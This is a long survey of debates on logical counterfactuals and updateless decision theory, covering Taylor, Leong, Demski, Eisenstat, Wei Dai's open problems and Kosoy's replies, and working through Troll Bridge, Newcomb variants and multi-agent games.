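In 2020 Taylor described a robot that learns that its source code is a program called A. It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A returns X. This makes it hard for the robot to keep its earlier belief that it could have taken Y, because what A returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, and a world in which A returns Y on that input is incoherent. Taylor thought that nobody had a good account of such worlds and that in a sense nobody could have one, because anyone who reasons about them for long enough reaches a contradiction. She proposed two ways of doing without such worlds.

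On the view she called counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While deciding, the agent does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it can tell. It can use the ordinary "if" sentences of classical logic, such as "if I take X, then Q follows", and choose the action that guarantees the highest expected utility.

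Suppose the robot comes to a fork with 10 on the left path and 5 on the right. Before it works out which way its program will go, it can establish that going left would get it 10 and going right would get it 5, so it goes left. Someone who has already run the program knows that the robot goes left, so for that person "if the robot goes right, it gets 5" is true only because the robot doesn't go right. "If the robot goes right, it gets a million" is true for the same reason.

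Taylor accepted that this makes possibility relative to what a person knows, and so makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. A commenter replied that the perspectives are not equally good, since whoever knows more is closer to the truth. But for the better-informed observer, every statement about the right-hand path is trivially true, so extra knowledge makes the comparison harder. Under nonrealism, the agent can also make the error in the five-and-ten problem if it becomes sure of its action before it has finished choosing. Because the agent uses everything it has observed, it also does not follow the policy it would have chosen in advance for counterfactual mugging.

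Taylor had been a nonrealist until shortly before she wrote, but had come to prefer an approach she called policy-dependent source code. A program cannot produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y after reading its code, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have read B instead of A. That world contains no contradiction. According to Taylor, the mistake in the original story is to change the robot's action but not the code it read. To avoid this mistake, the robot has to give up the usual assumption that its observations depend only on its earlier actions.

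In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the predictor reads A, sees that A takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected supposing a different function because the predictor examines the function the agent really has. In Taylor's version, if the robot had taken one box, the predictor would have read B instead and put the million in, so the act and the prediction would still match.

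The proposal is close to Schwarz's suggestion that an agent suppose it is a different kind of agent, and it has trouble with the same case. If other programmers far away happened to write a copy of A for their own robot, supposing that this robot runs B gives no clear reason to suppose that theirs does too.

Policy-dependent source code deals with spurious proofs. A proof that A returns X no longer leads to absurd conclusions about Y, because the robot believes that if it took Y, it would not be running A. Taylor concluded that the agent does not need the chicken rule to protect it from spurious proofs.

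### Which other program?

A reader objected that nothing determines what B is. Taylor agreed. She thought the choice of B often makes no difference to the decision but was still a theoretical problem. Another reader proposed the smallest possible change, in which B is A with one added line that returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. She also told Demski that some choices of B, including those made by adding a line of this kind, would be foolish enough for a troll to punish.

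Demski's main objection concerned the world in which the robot runs B. In that world, the robot's programmers must have written B, something must have led them to write it, and so on back to different random events or a different start to the universe. Suppose the robot has come to the same fork many times and learned that left yields 10 and right yields 5. A program that still goes right is peculiar, and the most likely world containing it may be peculiar too. Forks like this one might be very rare there, and going right might usually yield 100. The robot would then go right because of the payoffs in a world it does not live in.

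He illustrated this with a series of programs he called exception selves. The Nth normally goes left, but goes right once it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs have far higher rewards than the real one, then one of the first ten or so exception selves probably lives in a very good world. Suppose it is the tenth. Once the real robot has gone right on no more than a tenth of its turns, it has behaved exactly as that program would have, and the program would now go right. Going right therefore looks excellent, so the robot does it, then goes left until its share of right turns has again fallen to a tenth. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, although going left is always better. Demski admitted that he was reasoning loosely about an agent nobody had defined.

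Taylor asked in reply what to conclude if an agent that seems to maximise some quantity U goes right when left gives more U. Either going right maximises U after all, or the agent is maximising something else, or it is not a maximiser. A logical counterfactual requires the first conclusion, which she thought was the strangest of the three. She conceded that the other two might be strange enough to cause trouble, and compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem, in which an agent treats its act as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on the exception selves.

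In 2023 Taylor wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought when she proposed it. She still endorsed her separate treatment based on linear logic, a system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. That treatment lets an agent represent itself as having several options while also believing that a particular program produces its choice.

### Leong on choosing a definition

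In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) had tried to give logical counterfactuals a philosophical foundation by erasing part of what the agent knows until more than one consistent possibility remains. For example, an agent that ignores the fact that it will turn left can consider a complete history of the world in which it was always going to turn right. Leong called these possibilities raw counterfactuals, and at first held that all other counterfactuals had meaning only through their connection to raw ones.

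Leong soon withdrew that claim and argued that people construct counterfactuals for their own purposes. Leong compared counterfactuals to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its parts one by one until none of the originals was left. Whether it is still the same ship depends on what we want to use the name for. Leong thought we should likewise ask which definition of a counterfactual is useful for a given question, and that it was a mistake to ask what counterfactuals really are.

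Raw counterfactuals suit an agent that can list the states of the world compatible with its partial knowledge. But an agent often can't tell in advance which of its options are consistent, and may need to assign a value to an inconsistent one. Leong gives the example of a list with three entries: a mouse is alive, a cat is alive, and the same cat is dead. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the list implies that the mouse is dead. But someone who treats the list as a table of data can still look up the mouse and find that it is alive. Leong did not yet have a good answer to why an agent should care which inconsistent table has the highest value.

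By the start of 2022 Leong had come to think that only someone who already uses counterfactuals can make sense of them, and offered a $1,000 prize for the best post about this circularity. If we choose a definition of counterfactuals because it is useful, we have to judge its usefulness by imagining how different definitions would serve us in various circumstances, which is already counterfactual reasoning. One respondent thought that Pearl's causal graphs had solved the problem, but Leong answered that Pearl's approach leads to CDT, which most people on LessWrong had rejected because of Newcomb's problem. Another respondent thought the circularity was only an instance of a general problem, that nobody can justify a way of reasoning without relying on some reasoning. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong attributed part of the confusion to shifting between a naive picture, in which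 an agent has several real options, and a deterministic one, in which it has only one.

If Leong is right, we can't justify a definition of counterfactuals without using counterfactuals. This doesn't make every definition equally good, but it gives little help to someone who has to program one. A reply to Leong's earlier post compared counterfactuals to probabilities. Many people think that probabilities are subjective, but they don't conclude that anyone may believe anything, because a person's probabilities still have to be consistent with each other.

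### Eisenstat and the comparison with probability

Demski based *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* on the same comparison and gave Sam Eisenstat much of the credit. Demski had long resisted Eisenstat's argument from Troll Bridge because he did not believe anyone would find the correct counterfactuals. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think an agent needed them.

On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, agents can have very different beliefs about what would happen if they acted otherwise without being irrational, just as two people can look at the same sky and give different probabilities of rain. Someone who gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50% is irrational, because P(not A) has to equal 1 − P(A). Mathematicians could state this rule without first settling what everyone should believe about the weather. On this theory, the theorist's job is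 similarly to find the few rules that distinguish a rational set of counterfactual beliefs from an irrational one.

Demski used "counterfactual" in a narrow sense. An agent making a choice needs a value for each of its options, and he called these values counterfactual if they stay well defined even for an action the agent knows it will not take. He thought everyday remarks such as "if it had rained, we would not have come" usually report a conditional probability from another point of view, such as the speaker's own before the trip.

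### The permissive theory

Demski began with the weakest set of rules he could think of, in order to argue against it. In what he called permissive CDT, C(A|B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case", and there is one basic axiom:

C(A|B) & B → A

Suppose an agent believes that a light would come on if it pressed a button. If it presses the button and the light stays off, the belief was false. The axiom does not limit what the agent believes about buttons it never presses. A theorist could add further axioms, provided they were weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Although the axiom is weak, it goes beyond Leong's appeal to usefulness because it specifies how experience can refute a counterfactual belief.

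The permissive agent takes whichever action looks best according to its counterfactuals. It experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Demski did not make it try actions at random, because an agent that does so will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if there is one. The permissive agent can also cross the troll's bridge, since no axiom forces an agent that has proved "if I cross, the payoff is −10" to expect −10 from crossing.

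Eisenstat argued for a theory like this for some time, but Demski's Dutch book argument changed his mind. By 2021 the two mostly agreed that rational counterfactuals must stay closer to EDT than the permissive theory requires.

### Learning from repeated Newcomb problems

Demski also objected that agents following the permissive theory can fail to learn from experience. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with small sums. The transparent box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the opaque box whenever the agent is going to take that box alone. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, the market of betting programs described earlier, and two of the traders in it make different predictions about the payoff. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box.

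- On the physical hypothesis, the contents of the box do not depend on the act. Taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 1 + 10p.
- On the logical hypothesis, the contents match the act. Taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

| Probability of taking one box | Physical hypothesis: one box / both | Logical hypothesis: one box / both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 / $1 | $10 / $1 |
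| 1/2 | $5 / $6 | $10 / $1 |
| 1 | $10 / $11 | $10 / $1 |

Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market at the start. The agent normally takes both boxes, and the market can predict this. Both hypotheses then predict the $1 the agent receives, so the agent learns nothing about which is right.

The hypotheses make different predictions when the market can't predict what the agent will do. This can happen if the agent is considering taking one box as an experiment, and the value of the information roughly makes up for the dollar it expects to lose. With p at one half, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 from one box or $6 from both. The agent actually gets $10 from one box or $1 from both, as the logical hypothesis predicts. The logical trader should therefore make money on every such round and eventually take over the market.

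But in the permissive theory the market has a separate price for each counterfactual and keeps both prices after the agent acts. Say the logical trader buys one share in the payoff from one box at $5, and sells one share in the payoff from two boxes at $6. If the agent takes one box, it receives $10, and the price of the one-box share rises to $10. Because the agent has taken one box, p is now 1. Since the physical hypothesis still dominates, the price of the two-box share is now $11, the market's estimate of what taking both boxes would have paid.

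| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Share in one-boxing, bought at $5 | rises to $10, gain of $5 | falls to $0, loss of $5 |
| Share in two-boxing, sold at $6 | rises to $11, loss of $5 | falls to $1, gain of $5 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |
| Total if the market cancels bets about the act not taken | gain of $5 | gain of $5 |

With these stakes, the logical trader correctly predicts every payoff the agent receives but only breaks even, because its winnings on the act the agent takes are offset by its losses on the other act. The price of that other act depends only on the market's beliefs, and no later observation corrects it, because the agent never sees what the act would have paid in that round. The agent can therefore keep believing that it does better with both boxes, and keep taking both for $1 a round when it could have had $10.

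If the market instead cancelled bets about the act the agent didn't take, as it does with ordinary conditional bets, the logical trader would gain $5 whatever the agent did. Demski wanted a theory in which the agent learns this way.

Demski had looked for a strategy by which the logical trader could win and had not found one, but he did not claim to have proved that the physical hypothesis always survives. A commenter suggested that the price for the act not taken might not change, which would let the logical trader profit from the other share. Demski thought that the dominant hypothesis would move that price as soon as the agent's act was revealed to the market.

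Eisenstat at one point defended the stubborn agent. It takes one box only as an experiment, so it might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for any other reason. Demski agreed that nothing the agent does could refute this suspicion, but he did not think this justified a learning rule under which the agent accepts the physical hypothesis by default, since the same rule could stop an agent from learning about two banknotes by trying each one.

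### The inferential theory and the restrictive hybrid

Under the inferential theory, the opposite extreme from the permissive one, an agent should work out the consequences of an action just as it would those of new information. A Bayesian agent updates on the supposition that it will take the action. An agent that searches for proofs adds the action to its axioms and looks at what it can derive. Demski saw this as the central idea of EDT. He was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism combined it with the view that counterfactuals are subjective, because he thought the two ideas came from very different intuitions.

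The inferential theory passes Demski's bookmaker test but fails at Troll Bridge. If an agent has proved that crossing leads to −10 and then supposes that it crosses, it must conclude that it will get −10. The proof that keeps the agent off the bridge depends on this step.

Demski proposed a hybrid he called restrictive CDT. The agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations in every situation it actually meets, but it does not calculate them from the conditionals, so the two can differ in merely hypothetical situations. In the simplest example, both the counterfactual and the conditional expectations are +10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for staying off it. A bookmaker cannot exploit this agent because there is no difference to bet on. The Troll Bridge proof fails for it, as it does for any agent that chooses by independent counterfactuals. If the agent could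 prove that crossing leads to −10, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation would stay at +10 and it would cross safely. Löb's theorem therefore cannot be used to prove that crossing leads to −10, and there is no reason for the conditional expectation to fall. The two expectations differ only under the supposition that the agent has the proof, where no bookmaker can offer a bet.

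Demski thought it would be a different kind of problem if the troll blew up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differed. Such a troll punishes every agent that does not choose as EDT does, and EDT does not cross, so no agent could cross safely. Troll Bridge itself is troubling because the agent could simply cross and be fine.

### How to build the hybrid

In the illustration, the two sets of expectations agree by luck. A theory has to explain why they would agree in general, and Demski had not worked one out. He wanted rules strong enough to make an agent's counterfactuals come to match its conditionals as it learns, but not so strong that every proof about an action changes its counterfactual value.

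One possibility was to look for more axioms to add to the permissive theory, and another was to create a new kind of conditional bet. An ordinary bet on A given B combines a bet on "A and B" with a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. Because the bet is made up of ordinary sentences, logical proofs can change its price. Once the market has a proof of "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes", the price of "the agent crosses and the bridge does not explode" falls to zero, and the conditional probability of an explosion rises to one before anyone has stepped onto the bridge.

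Demski imagined a contract that traders could not split into parts. It would pay only after the agent had crossed and everyone had seen the result, and the market would refund the stake if the agent did not cross. A trader who had seen the proof and bet on an explosion would lose money each time the agent crossed safely, so the price of that bet could stay low. The logical trader in the repeated Newcomb problem would also win, because the market would cancel its bets on the act the agent did not take.

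The contract has a theoretical drawback, because conditional probability would no longer equal P(A & B) / P(B), even where P(B) is above zero. Philosophers have questioned that formula as a definition, but as far as Demski knew, they still accept that it holds in those cases. The agent would probably also need the chicken rule again, since bets on an action it is certain not to take would always be void. Demski did not expect the rule to bring back the Troll Bridge proof, because the agent might have crossed for a good reason, namely the contract's price. When a commenter pressed him for details of the contract, he conceded that it sounded like "a huge hack".

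### Objections to the hybrid

The same commenter argued that the troll could adapt to an agent that gets its counterfactuals from a system of reasoning, X, separate from Peano arithmetic. The troll could blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to ordinary logic, the Troll Bridge proof also works inside X. To avoid this, X must reject some step that ordinary logic allows, and the commenter thought that anyone who knew which step could repair the original logic and would not need a second system.

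Demski called this a serious concern. He replied that X could be very weak, since counterfactuals obey few rules on the subjective theory. He granted that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs might still develop a strong internal logic and become vulnerable. He now aimed only to define rationality broadly enough to allow an agent to cross the bridge, and was no longer trying to show that the agent that stays off it is irrational.

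The commenter did not think this explained how an agent should reason about the bridge. An agent that starts out believing that crossing is worth +10 crosses and finds its belief confirmed, while one that starts out believing it is worth −10 stays away and never finds out. Demski hoped to prove that an agent with no fear of catastrophe would eventually try the bridge, because it would want to settle any lasting disagreement between its counterfactual and conditional expectations. If he could prove this, agents could learn from experience what they could not work out by logic, but only if they had no disaster to fear from experimenting.

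It was also unclear how much Troll Bridge mattered. The problem affects agents that become certain of whatever they prove. A reader who worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from incomplete models, asked for a case in which an agent would do badly because it lacked this property. Demski had no example and did not want to call agents without the property defective. He thought they could quite plausibly cross the bridge without trouble by discarding any model that kept them off it, but he did not think studying them would reveal which reasoning was correct.

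### "Mostly settled"

Demski wrote that for about a year he had felt that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He thought the directions he described had a high chance of basically solving it, including for logical counterfactuals. In the same post, he lowered his confidence because he had not worked out a detailed theory, and he said he had not yet constructed any of the proposed solutions. When a reader was surprised by the claim, he replied that he should have stated it more modestly.

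The claim was also limited in scope, because Demski divided the open problems of decision theory into three groups and proposed to deal with only one of them.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem, Troll Bridge, Death in Damascus |
| Logical updatelessness | XOR blackmail, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging |
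| Rationality among several agents | The prisoner's dilemma, the game of chicken |

XOR blackmail illustrates this division. An agent whose expectations match EDT's pays when the letter arrives, and it can avoid paying only by choosing its policy before any letter comes. A policy of refusing saves $1,000 if there are no termites, because the predictor then sends no letter, and it does not change the damage if there are termites. A theory of counterfactuals alone therefore does not give FDT's verdict in this case or in Parfit's hitchhiker.

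Demski had often expressed doubts about logical updatelessness and warned that it might cause serious problems when agents interact, but he still thought it was the best hope for the cases in its group. He wrote that if his proposal worked, logical updatelessness and rationality among several agents would be what remained of decision theory.

MIRI reported Demski's claim in its newsletter, and noted that Alex Mennen had criticised one of the core arguments for it and that Demski had replied. Readers of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics and whether Demski still found the approach promising, but got no answer in the thread. Another reader offered to write up a theory that would cross the bridge and keep its counterfactuals consistent with its conditionals, but the theory did not cover how an agent learns.

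In January 2026 a commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* posted a survey of researchers' positions that the language model Claude had compiled. The survey lists Demski among those who consider the problem unsolved, citing the doubt about "correct" counterfactuals that he and Garrabrant expressed in their work on embedded agency. Demski had published that work before he made his proposal, so it doesn't show whether he has since abandoned the proposal.

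## Wei Dai's seven open problems, 2023

Even if someone worked out the mathematics of Demski's proposal, it would leave logical updatelessness and games between several agents unsolved. Wei Dai's September 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems that UDT had raised or failed to settle, only one of which is about how to define counterfactuals. In Dai's view, the field had gone from one major open problem, the choice between EDT and CDT in cases like Newcomb's, to many. Dai suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT, which Dai regards as MIRI's variant of UDT, as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented the research as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised.

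Dai, who had invented UDT, was also unsure whether it was the right kind of theory, whereas MIRI's researchers had mostly doubted that anyone could yet write down an exact version of a logical decision theory.

Dai soon took back part of the charge. MIRI had sent drafts of its papers for review, and Dai did not recall objecting to how they presented the theory, so the complaint was probably unfair. UDT had once looked like a clear advance to Dai too, and nobody knew then that its problems would stay open for so long. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares had also admitted something close to two of the seven problems. They wrote that they could not define logical suppositions or say how to learn from observation what depends on an agent's function.

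### Values that refer to oneself

Most people care more about themselves than about strangers. Philosophers call such a value indexical, because what it refers to depends on who holds it, as with the word "I". UDT cannot represent indexical values because its utility function does not mark anyone in a history of the world as "me", a point that came up in the argument over Bomb.

One could try to add such a mark, but selfish agents face another problem. Suppose a machine is about to make a copy of you. One of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If you are equally likely to end up as either copy, you want the chooser to give the two units away, because that is worth one unit to you on average, compared with half a unit if the chooser takes the single unit. But a copy as selfish as you are will take the single unit. So before the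 copying starts, you have a reason to make yourself less selfish.

This example comes from the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, an older post in which Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent.

- The agent values its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, works like this.
- The agent has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent itself.
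- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

An agent that values its perceptions and an agent whose concern keeps narrowing both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and neither is reflectively consistent. The agent with a built-in description of itself is consistent, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves. One reader answered that a brain only needs a pointer, much as a memory address in a computer refers to whatever that computer has stored there. This explains how people can be selfish without a description, but it does not help with copying, because each copy's pointer refers to that copy, so the two still want different things.

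Dai did not know what a selfish person should do about this. An AI whose concern keeps narrowing would freeze its current values, because doing so serves them. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and return to the values they had before. If they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish at all.

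Indexical values may also explain much of the argument about Bomb. One commenter thought that FDT's supporters in effect value all copies of themselves equally, while CDT's supporters care only about the copy they find themselves to be. The commenter concluded that the debate over which theory is more rational is mostly semantic. Dai agreed that this difference in values explains why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but pointed out that UDT can value some copies more than others, as long as those values never change with what the agent observes. Dai also denied that the issue was semantic, because a selfish person who follows CDT and can rewrite their own mind has an incentive to stop following CDT.

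Another reader objected that a decision theory does not value anything. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, an FDT agent wants only to get out of prison sooner, and it cooperates because its twin will make the same choice. This is right about the twins, but in Bomb, the agent who takes the left box dies so that others making the same decision can save $100. It is hard to see why an agent that cared only about itself would do that.

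A reader of the 2023 post proposed that an agent who is unsure whether it is the original or a copy should serve the original's interests. If Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and by paying $100 you might win the original $10,000. The proposal gives a selfish person a reason to pay, but only if Omega predicts by simulation.

### Anthropic reasoning as preference

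UDT treats disagreements about anthropic probabilities, such as the one over the Sleeping Beauty problem, as disagreements about what to value. In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of one half or two thirds.

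Suppose that at each waking she can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Under UDT, she compares a policy of always buying with a policy of never buying. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying is worth

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she buys at any price below two thirds of a dollar. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, it is worth

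0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

so she buys only below 50 cents. She bets like someone who gives tails a probability of two thirds in the first case and one half in the second, but the calculation uses only the coin's original odds. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* makes the same point about groups of agents, whose decisions change depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

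Dai had earlier considered a case with higher stakes, in which one theory of the universe implies that a trillion times as many people exist as its rival does. An experiment costing each person deciding one dollar would show which theory is true. They could instead skip it and assume the more populous theory, but they would die if that theory were false. For every person this kills in one kind of world, it saves a trillion people a dollar each in the other. Someone who adds up gains and losses across people may find this acceptable, while someone who cares about how the average person fares will pay the dollar. Dai concluded that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones.

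A reader of *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* complained that converting anthropic probabilities into preferences just moves the problem to an unspecified "preference". Dai replied that the conversion can still teach us something, because a person's strong intuitions about anthropic probabilities reveal something about their preferences. By 2023 Dai was less comfortable with the conversion. Dai knew of no good reason to think it wrong, but thought that it solved nothing until someone showed either which of these preferences are right or that there is no fact about which are right. Philosophers do not have a great record of solving ethical problems, so turning the original question into one about preferences may have made it harder.

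Some people think it also discards a legitimate question. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that two of the standard rules for anthropic probabilities have an epistemic justification that doesn't depend on what they lead an agent to do. On that view, there is a right answer to what Beauty should believe, and her betting policy does not reveal it. The post also calls people's confidence about such matters puzzling, including its author's own past confidence.

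### Games between agents that predict each other

Dai's list includes two problems about games. One is that agents race to commit themselves, and this race extends into logical time, the order in which agents work things out rather than the order in which they act. In a simple case, the game from 2010, a human demands $9 of the $10 on offer, and a superintelligence that predicts this settles for $1.

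A reader at the time found this unsurprising, because the human was behaving like a rock with "$9" written on it and the superintelligence could only make the best of that. Someone replying 13 years later in cousin_it's thread pointed out that the human is reasoning, and reasoning well. The human knows that the opponent will work out any demand and then choose the best response, so the human should demand as much as possible. The superintelligence could apparently avoid this by being logically updateless and settling on a demand regardless of what it later calculates about the human. But it would then have to choose before it knew much about the game, and if the human had done the same and settled on $9, they would both get nothing.

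The other problem is that game theory in general becomes more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. A prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs illustrates this. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs and have these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 1.2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two CDT agents defect and get 1 each. Two UDT agents should be able to do better, but it is unclear how. If both always cooperate, Alice gains much more than Bob. Bob could propose to defect with probability q while Alice always cooperates, which gives Alice 2 − 2q and Bob 1.2 + 1.8q. Any q between zero and one half leaves neither worse off than if both defected. Alice wants q to be zero, while Bob wants it to be one half. Identical agents could appeal to symmetry in the earlier game with equal payoffs, but this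 game is not symmetric. If each holds out for its preferred q, both may end up defecting.

Even when the payoffs are equal, the agents may not be identical. One reader of the 2023 post distinguished cooperating because the players are alike from cooperating because each knows the other's source code. The reader expected cooperation based on likeness to break down after small changes to one player's code, while UDT's supporters hope that it would not. If only exact copies cooperated, cooperation between UDT agents would have little practical use, since separately built agents would rarely have the same code.

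### A population in which CDT does better

Dai's 2023 list repeats "2TDT-1CDT", the first item on cousin_it's 2010 list of open problems. It concerns a prisoner's dilemma between strangers. With the payoffs used earlier for two copies, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

A large population consists of 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody can tell which kind of agent anyone else is. The agents meet in random pairs and play once.

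The CDT agents defect, because defecting pays 1 more whatever the partner does. The UDT agents have to choose a policy that all of them will follow. If they all defect, everyone gets 1. If they all cooperate, each UDT agent gets an average of

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

so they cooperate. Each CDT agent then gets an average of

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

If a CDT agent converted to UDT, its payoff would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, so it has no reason to convert. The UDT agents have no reason to change either, because if one of them decided to become a CDT agent, the others would reach the same decision by the same reasoning, and they would all get 1.

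If the proportions are reversed, so that only 10% of the agents use UDT, cooperating would earn the UDT agents 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 each, so they defect and everyone gets 1. In general, if p is the proportion of UDT agents, cooperating earns them 2p each, which beats defecting only when p is more than one half. When the UDT agents cooperate, the CDT agents average 1 + 2p.

| Population | UDT agents | CDT agents |
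|---|---|---|
| 90% UDT, 10% CDT | cooperate, average 1.8 | defect, average 2.8 |
| 10% UDT, 90% CDT | defect, average 1 | defect, average 1 |

UDT agents therefore gain nothing from being rare, while CDT agents gain a great deal. A CDT agent in this situation can understand UDT well and still have good reason to stay as it is. Dai thought this weakened one of the main arguments for UDT, which is that agents who follow other theories would want to become more like UDT agents if they could. He thought so because the situation is not especially contrived. For example, nobody in it punishes agents for the theory they follow.

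The reply in cousin_it's thread illustrates the problem with a story about evolution. A random mutation turns one member of a group of TDT agents into a CDT agent, and everyone knows about the mutation but not who has it. The mutant does better than the rest, and should take care not to become a TDT agent again, hand its decisions to a TDT machine, or accidentally let its choices become correlated with the others'. The reply raises the question of how people can know that they are not in the mutant's position, but does not conclude that TDT or UDT is wrong. According to the reply, Yudkowsky also came to think that the problem might be real.

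### Whether the advantage comes from being few

Several readers thought that the CDT agents did well because they were a minority and that their decision theory had little to do with it. One imagined a population made up entirely of UDT agents, with a few, say 10%, in red rooms and the rest in blue ones. If the agents in blue rooms cooperate, those in red rooms average 2 if they cooperate too and 2.8 if they defect. The agents in red rooms can reason as a separate group, so they defect and do exactly as well as the CDT agents did. The reader added that this holds only if the agents knew their rooms' colours from the start. An agent that first learned its room's colour by looking should be updateless about it and cooperate.

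Another reader imagined two groups that each choose a strategy to maximise their own average. The smaller group again defects and comes out ahead. On this view, the members of the large group are at a disadvantage because they care about more people, but none of them would want to become selfish, since that would make their group worse off.

Dai replied that the original case is not symmetrical in this way. A small group of UDT agents among CDT agents gains no advantage, so the decision theory does seem to matter. Dai also denied that TDT agents care about each other. A TDT machine would take over another one if it could do so without bad consequences for itself, which is not how anyone treats a person they care about.

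The reader answered with another thought experiment. A TDT agent has just woken up and knows nothing about the world or its own goals, which are written in a sealed envelope in front of it. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every other agent that is ever in this position. The commitment probably benefits each of them on average, so the agent makes it and will not later kill a sleeping TDT agent to steal five dollars. If this is right, something like concern for other TDT agents follows from the decision theory. But the argument works only if agents are updateless about their goals as well as their observations.

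The readers' point about minorities answers one version of the problem. A UDT agent in the CDT agent's exact position, knowing that its choice was independent of everyone else's, would do no worse, because it would defect too. Another reader made a similar point, comparing the CDT agent to someone who can cheat while everybody else believes that they cannot. But Dai asks whether the CDT agent should want to become a UDT agent whose choices are linked to the majority's, and it still should not.

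### Kosoy and the rock

Vanessa Kosoy, who had been developing a theory of agents that learn from incomplete models, disagreed that the problems were wide open. Kosoy thought all seven reduced to two questions within that theory, one of which was whether its agents learn to reach efficient outcomes by bargaining. In this bargaining, each agent first demands the best payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members ask for. Three players with identical starting beliefs end up cooperating. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, the other two may cooperate while it defects.

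The result therefore depends on the agents' starting beliefs, and Kosoy argued that no theory could avoid this. The argument uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

1. Replace one driver with a rock, which always goes straight. Any sane decision theory swerves, since 1 is better than −10. The rock gets 4.
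2. Suppose there is an ideal theory, X, that leads to a single definite outcome in every game. When X plays against X, the two sides are identical, so neither can come out ahead on average.
3. The best they can do is to use a shared coin toss to decide who goes straight, which gives each of them an average of 2.5.
4. So against an opponent that follows X, the rock does better than X does.

If no theory, even an ideal one, can be best in every game, then UDT has no special defect just because CDT agents sometimes do better. Another reader reached the same conclusion from the mixed population, saying that a decision procedure's performance depends largely on which procedures the other agents use.

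Dai was not persuaded that the two cases are alike. A rock is not a decision theory, and it is unsurprising that an object with no choices can be in an enviable position. The mixed population is puzzling because an agent that can choose its decision theory rejects UDT for what seems like a good reason. Dai wanted to know whether a CDT agent would have the same reason to reject Kosoy's theory.

Kosoy thought that it would not, because the agent could adopt a version of the theory under which it holds out longer than the others, and would do at least as well as before. Kosoy also found that some earlier claims in the discussion were wrong. For instance, three agents that lower their demands at very different speeds may all defect, and with more than two players, even identical agents can reach inefficient outcomes in some games. Dai found the revised account plausible, provided that the mathematics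 worked out.

The larger disagreement was about what the years since 2009 had shown. In Kosoy's summary, Dai believed that UDT had run into problems, that nobody had made progress on them, and that UDT might therefore have been the wrong approach entirely. Dai said this was a bit stronger than the post's wording but basically right. Kosoy thought researchers had made a lot of progress on the theory of agents, and that this progress supported the intuition behind UDT and its recommendations in many cases, but not any of the old attempts to formalise it.

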